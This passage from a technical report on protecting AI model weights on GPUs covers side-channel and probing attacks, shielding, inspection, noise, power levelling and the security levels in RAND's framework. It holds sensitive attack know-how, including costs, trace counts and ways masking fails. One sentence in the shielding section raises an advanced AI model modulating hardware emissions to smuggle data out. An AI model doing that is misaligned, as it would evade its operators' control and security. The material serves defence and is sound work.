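| Needles on the data bus, reported by GCN | Infineon security chip, process not reported | About $200,000 to develop commercially | Six months, then 6 to 7 hours per chip | Many cheap practice chips |
| Ion-beam imaging, by Zonenberg and colleagues | RP2350, 40 nm | Several hundred thousand dollars to buy a machine, or about $200 an hour to rent one | 1 to 2 weeks, then 1 to 2 days per chip | Practice chips and the target |
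| Optical probing, by Tajik and colleagues | FPGA, 28 nm | Not reported | Less than 10 working days | None necessarily |
| Laser snapshots, by Krachenfels and colleagues | FPGA, 60 nm | About $300 an hour with an operator; $7,200 in total | 24 hours of scanning | None necessarily |

Modern GPUs are harder to image than any of these targets. Krachenfels and colleagues say that a special lens can resolve about 200 nm and has made optical probing work on 10 nm chips. This resolution is still coarser than the width of the smallest memory cells on a current GPU, so signals from neighbouring cells would mix, though visible light gives a sharper image.

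The amount of data to be read matters at least as much. In the snapshot experiment, a scan of 16 registers, each holding one bit, took 65 seconds. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take 17 minutes, and reading the H100's register files, which hold about 277 million bits, would take 36 years. A denser chip would fit more bits into each scan, but laboratory attacks of this kind still threaten keys much more than whole models.

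### Why high-bandwidth memory is harder to tap

A GPU's memory stacks sit beside the processor on a thin slab of silicon inside the package. The industry also calls this slab an interposer, but it is a permanent part of the product, not an attacker's device.

| | DDR5 server memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Removable module in a socket | Stacks joined to the GPU inside its package |
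| Data on the wires in confidential mode | Encrypted, with repeated patterns | Unencrypted |
| Work needed for a tap | Open the server and insert a device | Reach microscopic wires inside the package and keep the GPU working |
| Published taps | TEE.fail, DDRop | Apparently none |
| Equipment cost | $159 to about $1,000 | Unknown; a chip laboratory |

An attacker can't remove HBM and read it elsewhere, as they might with a memory module. Prising the stacks off would break thousands of tiny joints, and HBM, like other DRAM, loses its contents without power and regular refreshing, so a useful tap has to work on a running GPU.

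The data on the wires are unencrypted, so the difficulty is physically tapping the wires. To use needles, the attacker would have to cut through the package and reach wires roughly a micrometre wide or less without breaking neighbouring wires. Each needle would also add an electrical load to its wire, which might corrupt a signal carrying billions of bits a second.

Probing with a laser avoids that problem. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) tested this on an FPGA built from several chips on a silicon interposer, the closest published comparison to a GPU package. The researchers located the circuits that drive signals across the interposer and found them comparatively easy to probe. On a GPU, the equivalent circuits are near the edges of the chip, under the heat sink. An attacker would need optical access to them while removing up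 to 700 W of heat, or would have to run the GPU slowly so that it produces less heat.

Averaging would be easier when the GPU runs a language model, because it rereads the same weights for every pass. If it reads 75 GB of weights in 25 milliseconds and the attacker needs 100,000 repetitions, measuring one wire would take about 42 minutes. The H100's memory interface has 5,120 data wires, so measuring them all with one laser would take about five months.

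The number of repetitions is only an illustration. The reads would also have to occur in the same order and with the same timing on every pass, which a GPU doesn't guarantee. If the model runs on eight GPUs, the attacker has to repeat the work on each. HBM therefore gives real protection against a technician with a circuit board, but its protection against a patient, well-equipped laboratory hasn't been measured.

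### Circuits planted before delivery

A planted circuit can create a new leak, whereas probing and passive side channels rely on data the chip already holds or leaks. An attacker could add the circuit to the design, through an engineer's changes or a circuit block bought from another company. They could also alter the masks that pattern the chip in the factory, or add a component during packaging. Packaging is especially sensitive for GPUs because every weight crosses the interposer unencrypted.

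Suppose a planted circuit wastes a little power whenever the current bit of a secret key is 1, and moves to the next bit every second. Anyone who can read the card's power sensor a few times a second, as in Energon, would learn a 256-bit key in just over four minutes. The same circuit would need about 18,000 years to leak 70 GB of weights. Unless it can use a fast connection such as the network, a planted circuit is therefore most useful for stealing a key that unlocks the weights elsewhere.

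There is little evidence of real cases. In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods found that a command in the test interface of an Actel/Microsemi ProASIC3 FPGA could read out its configuration despite encryption. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) calls this a bug that "might be a backdoor". Slides for the University of Cambridge's *Security, Reliability and Backdoors* (2014) quote a statement that these devices have no readback mechanism. Still, a forgotten test function would look much the same as a deliberate back door, and the case doesn't show that an outsider altered the chip.

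There seems to be no public evidence of a planted circuit in a data-centre GPU, but this is only weak reassurance because a well-made circuit could stay dormant until it received a trigger. Defenders can use laser imaging to look for such circuits, as work cited in *TroLL* (2023) did. However, if someone tampered with only a few GPUs, finding that one is clean is little evidence that the next one is.

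### Who could do it, and what one chip would give them

Skill limits who can carry out a laboratory attack more than money does. Universities and failure-analysis companies rent out the machines, and *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) cites a laser set-up that cost around $100,000. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) says that ion-beam machines take a lot of training, and companies such as TechInsights and Texplained specialise in taking chips apart.

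Automation is reducing the skill these attacks require. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues loaded known keys into a practice chip, took laser images of it and trained neural networks to read the key bits from the images. The networks then recovered unknown keys from other chips of the same type, without anyone working out the chip's layout. The targets included the key memory of a 20 nm FPGA.

So a small expert firm could realistically attack older or simpler chips. Extracting a key from a current GPU would probably take a specialised laboratory with a large budget and many GPUs it could destroy. Altering a GPU during production requires an insider or control over a supplier, which suggests the attacker would be a state or one of a few companies in the supply chain. These are judgements, because nobody has published the cost of either attack on a GPU.

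The value of one successful attack depends on what other machines share:

| Secret taken from one GPU or server | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Key that every device shares, as on some pay-TV cards | The whole fleet |
| Key unique to one chip | That chip's encrypted data, or its identity |
| Model weights | The model, wherever else it runs |

Giving each chip a unique key only partly limits the damage, because all chips of one type have the same layout and an attacker can reuse the method on them. The attacker still needs physical possession of each chip. CBS News reports Tarnovsky's claim that his technique would work on the whole Infineon family.

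A stolen attestation key is even more dangerous, because an attacker with one GPU's private key could sign reports in that GPU's name for as long as customers accept the key. TEE.fail signed reports this way with CPU keys.

### Why reserved capacity hides little from a direct probe

An operator can reserve some of a GPU's SMs for random dummy work, so that an antenna or power sensor picks up their signals mixed with those of the real calculation. If this doubles the noise, a correlation attack needs about four times as many traces. A laser or needle picks up mainly the spot it is aimed at, and activity elsewhere on the chip doesn't change that spot's value, so someone reading a clean signal from a wire may need no more traces than before.

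Masking, which splits a secret into random parts, also gives much less protection. Krachenfels and colleagues read these three parts of one byte of a masked key:

| Part | Value in binary |
|---|---|
| First | 10100110 |
| Second | 00101000 |
| Third | 00111001 |
| Secret byte | 10110111 |

Each bit of the secret byte is 1 if an odd number of its three parts have a 1 in that position. Any two parts reveal nothing about the byte, but a snapshot contains all three. If the attacker knows the register positions, reading a whole key costs an estimated $325 with three parts and $540 with five. This cost rises only in proportion to the number of parts, whereas the number of traces needed for a noisy power attack grows exponentially.

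Mitard and colleagues also conclude that hiding and masking do not protect a frozen chip. Both defences work by stopping an attacker from combining many measurements, but here one measurement is enough.

Reserved capacity could help somewhat if it were used to keep moving the secret. Optical probing without a frozen chip has to average many repetitions at one spot, so a GPU that assigned work to different SMs at random would disrupt some of the averaging. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest giving each bit several possible registers and choosing between them at every clock cycle, but they knew of no working design. Four registers per bit would require four times the storage, plus circuits to control the moves. GPU software can change which SM does a task, but it can't move the wires to HBM or the fuses that hold a key.

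Protection against direct probing has to be part of the chip or package. Covic and colleagues propose covering the back of the chip with a metal shield that, when cut, stops the chip from working. They estimate that the shield's connections would take up 16% of the area of a 10-core Intel processor. A buyer can't add such a shield to a finished GPU or get the same effect by leaving 16% of its SMs idle.

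## Guarding, shielding and testing an installation

Most physical attacks need a person or a device close to the GPU, so the first defence is to keep attackers away from it. This uses none of the GPU's capacity. The table lists the measures in the order an operator would normally take them.

| Step | Access level it mainly stops | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control who gets in | Inside the case, chip surface | Guards, escorts, slower repairs | Cleaners, contractors and dishonest staff |
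| Inspect deliveries | Factory | Test equipment and delays | Altered units outside the sample |
| Detect opened cases | Inside the case, chip surface | Sensors and false alarms | Alarms switched off during repairs |
| Shield rooms or racks and filter power lines | Nearby | Building work planned years ahead | Open doors, small gaps, unfiltered cables |
| Measure what still escapes | None directly, but it finds faults in the shield | Radio equipment and expert time | Too few traces or the wrong frequency |

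There seem to be no public prices for shielding a hall of GPUs, so an operator would need quotes from builders before comparing shielding with the other steps.

### What the security levels ask for

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for companies that hold valuable model weights. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and one at SL5 could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

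RAND reports that many experts think nobody could leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the files are so large and the channels so slow. RAND still takes these attacks seriously because they can reveal a key that unlocks the weights. It cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room.

For physical protection, SL1 relies largely on the guards at ordinary cloud data centres, but SL5 requires far more. The first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), adapts the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. All hardware with a network path to the protected models must stay inside "Red Zones" built to those rules.

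A Red Zone needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning, which should stop outsiders from analysing the power line. The draft bans wireless devices, and it also bans windows where safety codes allow. Racks that process the protected models also need their own shielding. The draft concentrates on measures like these because a company can't add them at short notice.

Few AI data centres are likely to meet such a standard today. In the talk *Security*, a speaker at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though no company had said so publicly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely require enough protection against escaping signals.

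That may change. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026).

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models. It argues that companies could build them now with proven technology. But they would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

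### Keeping people away from the hardware

Thiergart and colleagues allow only the most thoroughly vetted staff into a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. An escort stays with everyone else, including a supplier's technician, and logs what they do. Each entrance is a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors that stops one person from following another in.

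Cleaners and maintenance workers are a weak point because they have a good reason to be in the room. RAND recounts that attackers posing as overnight cleaners fitted keyloggers to computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. Electronic locks and cameras can fail too. RAND describes researchers who forged hotel key cards and intruders who hacked a security company's cameras.

Repairs bring many people to the racks. Suppose a hall has 10,000 GPUs and 5% of them need hands-on repair each year, which means 500 visits, or about ten a week. If two vetted employees watched each visit for two hours, they would spend 2,000 working hours a year on it, roughly one full-time job. That salary is small compared with the price of 10,000 GPUs, but waiting for an escort keeps broken machines out of service longer.

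Intrusion alarms help only if guards arrive before the attacker finishes. The SL5 draft limits guards' response time to 5 minutes for rooms where secret material lies open and 15 minutes for rooms where staff lock it in approved containers. A working GPU hall resembles the first case, since the weights are in use all the time. Guards who arrive in 5 minutes would interrupt a probe attack like BarraCUDA, which recorded signals for days. They might be too late to stop someone from fitting a DDRop interposer, which takes minutes.

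An antenna outside the room can pick up signals without setting off any alarm. The controlled area should therefore include the neighbouring rooms and corridors, and the floors above and below. Even this leaves some risk, because Xiao and colleagues received usable signals from more than 10 m away with a dish antenna.

### Deliveries and opened cases

Guards can't help if someone altered the equipment before it arrived. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. A power supply would be a natural place to hide a current sensor, so inspectors should check more than the GPUs.

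Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that memory isolation keeps the host computer out, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also want inspectors to examine critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. An X-ray can show an extra component on a circuit board but is unlikely to show a few altered transistors among the billions in a GPU.

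Inspecting a small sample can easily miss a targeted attack. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 GPUs in a delivery of 1,000, and the buyer recognises every altered GPU it inspects. A random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one altered GPU. To raise the chance to 95%, the buyer would have to inspect about 260. If the attacker altered only one GPU, a sample of 50 would have a 5% chance of including it.

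Apple checks every server in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. According to the company's 2024 description, it takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while an outside observer monitors them. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks, and customers' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

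Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who controls one server from directing a chosen person's requests to it, which limits what a single opened machine can reveal. These measures address tampering and would not stop an antenna from receiving whatever the servers radiate. They also suit a company that designs its own chips and servers. Most GPU operators buy both, so they have less evidence to check a delivery against.

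Tamper switches and seals matter because an attacker with brief access can install something that collects passwords or keys later. For this reason, RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against physical access. After an unexplained alarm, the operator should take the server out of service, inspect it and replace every key it held.

An attacker may avoid triggering a switch on the case, and staff may disable it during repairs. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection to extend to the GPU's computing cores and memory, where the data are unencrypted. The chip could erase its secrets when it detects an attack, but Mitard and colleagues' attack on FPGAs shows that an attacker can sometimes freeze a chip before its alarm responds. Buyers need to press chip makers for these protections years in advance.

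### Shielding rooms and racks

A metal enclosure reflects and absorbs radio waves. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would prevent the far-field leakage they measured, with no change to the calculation. They consider near-field signals harder to contain, because a near-field attacker has unrestricted access to the device and could remove the shield. Shielding therefore works only if guards and locks keep attackers away from it.

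The SL5 draft requires a 100-decibel (dB) reduction in field strength between 1 kHz and 10 GHz for racks that process protected models. Every 20 dB makes the field ten times weaker, so 100 dB makes it 100,000 times weaker. Moving an attacker's antenna from 1 m to 100 km away in open air would have the same effect. The required frequency range covers the memory and core clock signals in all the radio attacks described earlier.

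Small gaps can ruin this protection. Engineers often estimate the attenuation of a gap with the formula

attenuation in dB = 20 × log₁₀(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength and L is the gap's longest dimension. The wavelength at 5 GHz is 6 cm, so a gap 3 mm long gives about 20 dB and one 3 cm long gives none. The formula is only approximate, but it shows how a damaged door seal could reduce a 100 dB enclosure to a small fraction of its rating.

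Every opening needs its own treatment:

- **Doors** need metal contacts around the edge, which wear out. A mantrap with two shielded doors keeps one closed while people pass through.
- **Cables** can pick up signals inside the enclosure and radiate them outside. Power cables need filters where they cross the shield, and optical fibre can replace copper for data.
- **Cooling** needs openings for air or pipes. Air can pass through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes that blocks radio waves. This restricts the flow, which is a problem when a rack produces 100 kW of heat.

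The SL5 draft requires both a shielded room and shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, because the two fail at different times. A rack's shielding still works when someone leaves the room's door open, and it protects against a receiver hidden in the hall. But a technician has to open the rack to repair it. If other GPUs in the rack are still running a protected model, their signals can escape into the room, so the operator should stop that work first.

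Power filters can block signals at a GPU's clock frequencies, but they must let the 50 or 60 Hz supply through, and slower changes in the load pass through as well. A meter outside could still record the slow rise and fall in power during a training run. Hiding this pattern would require batteries or a steadier load.

Thiergart and colleagues give another reason to shield racks: an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the hardware's emissions to send data out. This is speculative for a model, but RAND cites work in which an ordinary program did something similar, using a computer's memory bus to transmit a Wi-Fi signal.

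### Devices in the owner's hands

None of these measures protects a camera, car or robot that a company has sold to the attacker. *BarraCUDA* assumes such an attacker, who can open the device and place a probe wherever the signal is strongest. Nvidia's advice to prevent physical access does not help in this case. Devices in public places are also exposed, and Alhalawani and colleagues point out that they usually have weaker physical protection than servers.

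A tougher case still slows the attack. RAND lists drilling, acid, freezing and electromagnetic probing among the ways to defeat protected hardware, and thinks that probably only large organisations develop the skill to use them. A company that fears an attack by such an organisation should keep its most valuable weights off the device and run that part of the model on a guarded server. This requires a permanent network connection and makes the model slower to answer.

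### Testing what still escapes

Operators can check their shielding with test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which compares runs on fixed and random values. *BarraCUDA* varied a weight in this test to position its probe, but operators can vary the input data instead. They should do the fixed and random runs in random order, so that a slow change in temperature doesn't look like a leak.

If the signal doesn't depend on the data, the two groups should have the same average at every moment, apart from chance. The tester compares them with Welch's t-test:

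t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The m's are the averages of the two groups at one moment, the s's are their standard deviations and the n's are the numbers of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

Suppose the averages are 50.5 and 50.0, and both standard deviations are 10:

| Traces in each group | t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 | Pass |
| 40,000 | 7.1 | Fail |

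The leak is the same in both rows, so a pass means only that the tester didn't find a leak with that number of traces. An attacker who can record for longer may still find one.

An installation can also pass a test because the tester measured at the wrong frequency or in the wrong position. In one experiment with Llama on an RTX 4090, the monitoring software showed the core clock rising from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz, but Horvath and colleagues found the leak at 2,565 MHz and almost no signal at 2,865 MHz. A tester should therefore scan a range of frequencies, with the antenna near each door, vent and cable.

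The test also misses some kinds of leak. Both groups of traces come from the same model, which runs the same layers in the same order whether the data are fixed or random. An installation could therefore pass and still leak the model's architecture through the wall to the ModelSpy attack. To test for that, the operator has to run different models and check whether their signals differ. The t-test also compares the traces one moment at a time, so it can miss a secret that shows up only when an attacker combines measurements from several moments.

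Some failures are false alarms. Even without a leak, t goes beyond 4.5 in either direction by chance at about 7 samples in a million. The traces that Alhalawani and colleagues recorded on the Raspberry Pi had about 11 million samples each, so testing every sample should produce around 76 false alarms. Their classifier's success at recognising words is much better evidence of a leak than a few t values beyond 4.5 would have been. Repeating the test with new traces rules out most false alarms, because each is very unlikely to recur at the same sample.

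Even a real leak may be useless to an attacker. The test looks for any difference, as *BarraCUDA* explains, and normally needs far fewer traces than an attack. Horvath and colleagues found clear differences between fixed and random inputs with 50,000 far-field traces. They used 2 million to try to identify individual weights, with only limited success.

### From a correlation to a number of traces

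After a failed test, the operator can estimate how much work an attack would take. They know the model's weights and inputs, so they can predict the signal for the correct weight and calculate its correlation, ρ, with the recorded traces.

An attacker has to distinguish this correlation from that of a wrong guess, which should be near zero but varies by chance. With n traces, each measured correlation has a random error of about 1/√n, and the difference between two of them has an error of about √(2/n). For the right guess to beat a given wrong guess 99.99% of the time, ρ must be at least 3.72 times that error:

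ρ = 3.72 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 28/ρ²

Mangard, Oswald and Popp give this rule for small correlations in their textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* (2007). At ρ = 0.01, the attacker needs about 280,000 traces. BarraCUDA needed an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, which would imply a correlation of about 0.01.

The same formula gives the effect of a shield. The table starts with ρ = 0.01 outside an unshielded room. It assumes that most of the noise comes from the attacker's own receiver and that the attacker collects 1,000 usable traces a second.

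| Shielding | Correlation | Traces needed | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 280,000 | Under 5 minutes |
| 20 dB | 0.001 | 28 million | 8 hours |
| 40 dB | 0.0001 | 2.8 billion | 32 days |
| 100 dB | 0.0000001 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | About 89,000 years |

A shield helps less at first if most of the noise comes from other circuits in the GPU, because it weakens that noise and the signal that leaks the secret equally. The correlation hardly changes until both are faint enough for the receiver's own noise to matter, so the operator should measure the correlation outside the finished shield instead of calculating it from the shield's rating.

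The rule also compares the right guess with only one wrong guess. For an 8-bit weight, the right value should still beat all 255 wrong ones at least 97% of the time. With the 5,106 candidates in the Llama experiment, an average of about 0.5 wrong guesses per attempt would beat the right one by chance. Reducing the risk that any wrong guess wins to 1% takes about 43/ρ² traces, or 430,000 at ρ = 0.01. Neighbouring weights produce similar signals, so separating them can take many more.

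However, the attacker can reuse the same traces for many weights in a layer, with a different prediction for each, so the number of weights mainly affects computing time.

The rate of 1,000 traces a second is also only an example. At 50 a second, collecting 280,000 traces would take just over an hour and a half. The secret has to stay the same throughout, so operators can also limit an attack on a key by changing it regularly. If they change it every hour, an attacker who records 1,000 traces a second gets at most 3.6 million traces per key, which is enough only if the correlation is above about 0.003. A model's weights may stay the same for months, which gives the attacker much more time.

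## Hiding the signal with noise, dummy work and constant power

Shields and guards keep attackers away from a GPU's signals without changing the signals. An operator can also change the signals by having the GPU do unneeded work. Engineers call this hiding. Any computing units, time or power it uses are reserved capacity, because the operator can't use them to serve customers.

| Method | What the GPU does | What it can conceal | Main cost |
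|---|---|---|---|
| Random dummy work | Some SMs calculate with random numbers | Weights, and layers if there is enough dummy work | SMs and electricity |
| Constant power | Dummy work fills each dip in power | Training cycles, tokens and long layers | Electricity and cooling |
| Padding | Every request takes the same time or fills the same batch | Answer lengths and the timing of requests | Waiting and wasted calculations |
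| Units kept switched on | Idle circuits stay powered | Which circuits a program has just used | Electricity |

### How noise lengthens an attack

A correlation attack needs about 28/ρ² traces, where ρ is the correlation between the right prediction and the measured signal. To see how noise changes ρ, let S be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the part of the signal that the attacker can predict. Let N be the variance of everything else. If the two parts are independent,

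ρ² = S / (S + N)

In attacks on weights, N is far larger than S. At ρ = 0.01, for example, it is about 10,000 times as large. The S in the denominator then hardly matters, which gives

traces needed ≈ 28 × N / S

The number of traces an attack needs grows in proportion to the noise variance. An attack that needs 300,000 traces, recorded at 1,000 a second, takes 5 minutes. If the operator raises the noise variance a thousandfold, the attacker needs 300 million traces, which take 83 hours to record. Variance grows with the square of amplitude, so the operator has to make the noise amplitude about 32 times as large.

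Whether 83 hours is long enough depends on the secret. If an operator replaces a cryptographic key every hour, the attacker can collect little more than 1% of the 300 million traces for each key. A replaced key is usually useless, though it can still decrypt any data encrypted with it that the attacker copied earlier.

A model's weights may stay in use for three months, about 26 times as long as 83 hours. The noise variance would have to rise about 26,000-fold to keep an attacker from recovering the weights in that time. Many servers may also run the same weights, and an attacker who can record ten of them at once needs about 8 hours instead of 83. Replacing the model doesn't undo the theft, because the stolen weights still work.

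Noise may protect prompts better than it protects secrets that an attacker can measure thousands of times, because a user normally sends a prompt only once. Alhalawani and colleagues needed only one trace per word on their Raspberry Pi, but if noise spoils that trace, the attacker has no others to average it with. How much noise this would take on a GPU is unknown, and an attacker could recover some of the lost accuracy by training a classifier on noisy traces.

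### Why a small reserve may add nothing

An attacker wants a weight that one SM is using on a GPU with 100 busy SMs, each of which adds one unit of noise variance. If the operator switches 10 of the other SMs from real work to random dummy work, those 10 still add 10 units of noise variance. The attacker therefore needs as many traces as before, but the GPU's throughput has fallen by 10%.

More generally, let r be the share of SMs in the reserve and d the noise variance of a dummy SM compared with that of a working one:

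new noise / old noise = 1 + r × (d − 1)

When d is 1, the ratio is 1 for a reserve of any size. To raise the noise a thousandfold with a tenth of the SMs, d would have to be about 10,000, which means the current in each dummy SM would swing 100 times as widely as in a working one. Such a swing is hardly realistic, because an SM's current can vary only between idle and full load.

The result is different if some of the SMs were idle, or if the dummy work is noisier than the real work.

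| Starting point | Change | Noise before | Noise after | Traces needed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 busy SMs | 10 do equally noisy dummy work | 100 | 100 | Unchanged | 10% lower |
| 100 busy SMs | 10 do dummy work with 5 times the variance | 100 | 140 | 1.4 times | 10% lower |
| 100 busy SMs | 10 do dummy work that rises and falls in step | 100 | 190 | 1.9 times | 10% lower |
| 50 busy and 50 idle SMs | All 50 idle SMs do dummy work | 50 | 100 | 2 times | Unchanged |

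Dummy work in step makes more noise because the currents add up. Ten SMs whose currents rise and fall together produce a swing ten times as large as one SM's, and so 100 times the variance. But because all ten follow one pattern, an attacker with a second sensor near them could record the pattern and subtract it.

Dummy work takes the least GPU capacity when it runs on SMs that would otherwise be idle. The network that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *Kraken* used four of the Orin Nano's eight SMs, so the other four could have run dummy work without displacing anything, though they might still have slowed the real work by competing for memory or power. Data-centre operators try to keep few SMs idle, so they have fewer to use for dummy work.

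The example also assumes that every SM contributes equally to the measurement, which is wrong for a probe held over the chip. If the magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, as it does for a small loop of current, an SM twice as far from the probe as another adds only 1/64 as much noise variance. Dummy work then helps much more beside the target than on the far side of the chip, where it hardly helps at all. However, the operator doesn't know where the attacker will put the probe.

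An antenna several metres away picks up signals from all the SMs about equally. But the receiver's own noise may exceed the noise from the whole GPU, in which case extra dummy work makes little difference.

A reserve can also weaken the signal instead of adding noise. If all 100 SMs use the target weight on the same inputs at the same moment, moving 10 of them to dummy work makes the signal 10% smaller. The attacker then needs about 1.2 times as many traces, which is still a small gain for giving up a tenth of the GPU.

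Dummy work must use fresh random numbers in every run. If it repeats the same calculation, it adds the same amount to every trace, which doesn't change the correlations the attacker computes. It must also run at the same time as the real calculation and emit the same frequencies, or the attacker can filter it out.

An operator can test the reserve's effect directly by measuring ρ at the same spot with the reserve on and off. If ρ falls from 0.010 to 0.008 with the reserve on, the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many traces. The operator can then judge whether that is worth the lost throughput.

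### Jamming and decoys against ModelSpy

ModelSpy recovers a model's architecture from memory traffic over milliseconds, so adding noise to the arithmetic does little against it. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming the radio signal or running dummy models alongside the real one. They don't report testing either method as a defence, or how much overhead either would add.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence for jamming is that ModelSpy became less accurate near a busy Wi-Fi access point. The access point transmitted at 5.18 GHz, and the attackers had tuned their radio close to that, at 5 GHz. A real attacker could retune to anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz, so a jammer would have to cover that whole range, which they warn could disrupt Wi-Fi. Many countries also ban jammers. The one clear advantage of jamming is that it uses none of the GPU's capacity.

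Dummy models do use GPU capacity. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method curbed a magnetic side channel, but they expect it to lengthen inference significantly and cost AI companies money. In the power-cable experiment by Maia and colleagues, other work had to fill nearly half of the GPU to confuse the classifier, which gives a rough idea of how much capacity dummy models might need. Even after giving up that much, an operator might still be vulnerable to an attacker who trains a classifier on mixed workloads.

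The dummy model also has to move data through memory. A language model that serves few users at once spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so a dummy model that reads as much data would roughly halve the real model's speed.

If a different decoy runs each time, the attacker can line up many recordings and average them until only the real model's pattern remains. If the decoy never changes, its pattern also remains after averaging, but the attacker may then be able to separate the two architectures and try both.

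### Levelling the power

An operator can also try to keep the GPU's power constant. Whenever the real work draws less than a chosen level, dummy work makes up the difference:

filler power = chosen level − power of the real work

If three equally long steps draw 700, 500 and 800 W and the operator holds the total at 800 W, the filler draws 100, 300 and 0 W. The GPU uses a fifth more electricity. The real work needn't slow down if the filler runs only in the gaps and leaves the GPU within its power and temperature limits.

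No controller levels power perfectly. Suppose this one shrinks the largest difference between steps from 300 W to 15 W, a twentieth as much. If the attacker can align and average repeated recordings, about 400 of them would give the same signal-to-noise ratio as one did before. ModelSpy's captures lasted 0.12 seconds on average, so 400 would take only 48 seconds to record.

Levelling must also be faster than the changes it is meant to hide. The table shows what a controller that evens out power over about 1 millisecond could do.

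| What changes | Time scale | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and communication in training | Around seconds per cycle | Yes, if the filler covers the whole dip |
| Start of each new token | About 25 milliseconds, for a large model | Largely |
| Layers in a small or slow model | Several milliseconds each | Largely |
| Layers in a large model with 80 layers and 25 milliseconds per token | About 0.3 milliseconds each | No |
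| Bit flips that depend on a weight | Less than a nanosecond to a few nanoseconds | No |

At 1 GHz, a millisecond contains a million clock cycles, so the tiny difference in current between a weight of 3 and a weight of 5 ends long before the controller can respond. A faster software controller wouldn't solve this, because launching a kernel alone takes thousands of cycles.

Electrical engineers, who smooth power for a different reason, face the same limit. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, concludes that software can smooth changes it can schedule, but is generally too slow to suppress resonances in power converters or handle the sudden imbalance after a grid fault.

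A GPU that draws constant power could still leak the layers of the model it runs through radio emissions. If the dummy work only does arithmetic, the SMs stay busy but memory traffic rises and falls as before. Dummy work meant to stop ModelSpy would also have to read and write memory whenever the real model pauses.

### Power smoothing for the grid

Some operators already fill dips in GPU power, though they do it to protect the electricity supply rather than to hide a signal. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, traces the dips to the moments in training when the GPUs stop calculating to exchange results. Tens of thousands of GPUs do this together, so the whole site's power demand swings up and down.

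According to Nvidia, power stations may take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can also cause resonances and strain equipment. Nvidia's GB200, which combines CPUs and GPUs, therefore has settings that smooth the GPUs' power. This smoothing probably also hides some of the power variation that an eavesdropper could measure, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

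| Setting | What it does | What an eavesdropper might still see |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp rate | Limits how fast power can rise or fall | That work started or stopped, with a blurred edge |
| Power floor | Keeps power above a minimum | All differences above the minimum |
| Stop delay | Keeps power up for a while after work ends | Pauses longer than the delay |

With a power floor of 600 W, phases that would draw 300 and 500 W look the same, but phases that draw 650 and 800 W still differ. The floor hides the deepest dips, which are the easiest for an attacker to see.

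Software can do something similar. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster in which the training program detects when power is about to dip and launches dummy kernels to fill the gap. These kernels can draw nearly 800 W per GB200 accelerator, and they back off to avoid slowing the training. If the gaps take up a fifth of the time, the filler adds at most about 160 W per accelerator on average. The paper reports that the filler completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a large cluster.

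Such filler could hide training from an inspector who relies on a building's power meter. Hiding it from a sensor on one card is harder, because the sensor might still pick up the small changes as dummy kernels start and stop, even if these cancel out across thousands of GPUs.

The stated aim of power smoothing is grid stability. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes the problem as "stabilizing the power load on the utility". Nobody seems to have published a test of power smoothing against a side-channel attack, so a defender shouldn't count it as protection yet. A company that already pays for smoothing could test it at little extra cost by recording traces from several known models with the feature on and off, then checking whether a classifier can still tell the models apart.

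### Padding every request to the same size

Levelling hides how hard the GPU is working, and padding hides how long it works or how much data it handles. The best-measured example of padding on GPUs is Telekine, a 2020 research system that predates Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs.

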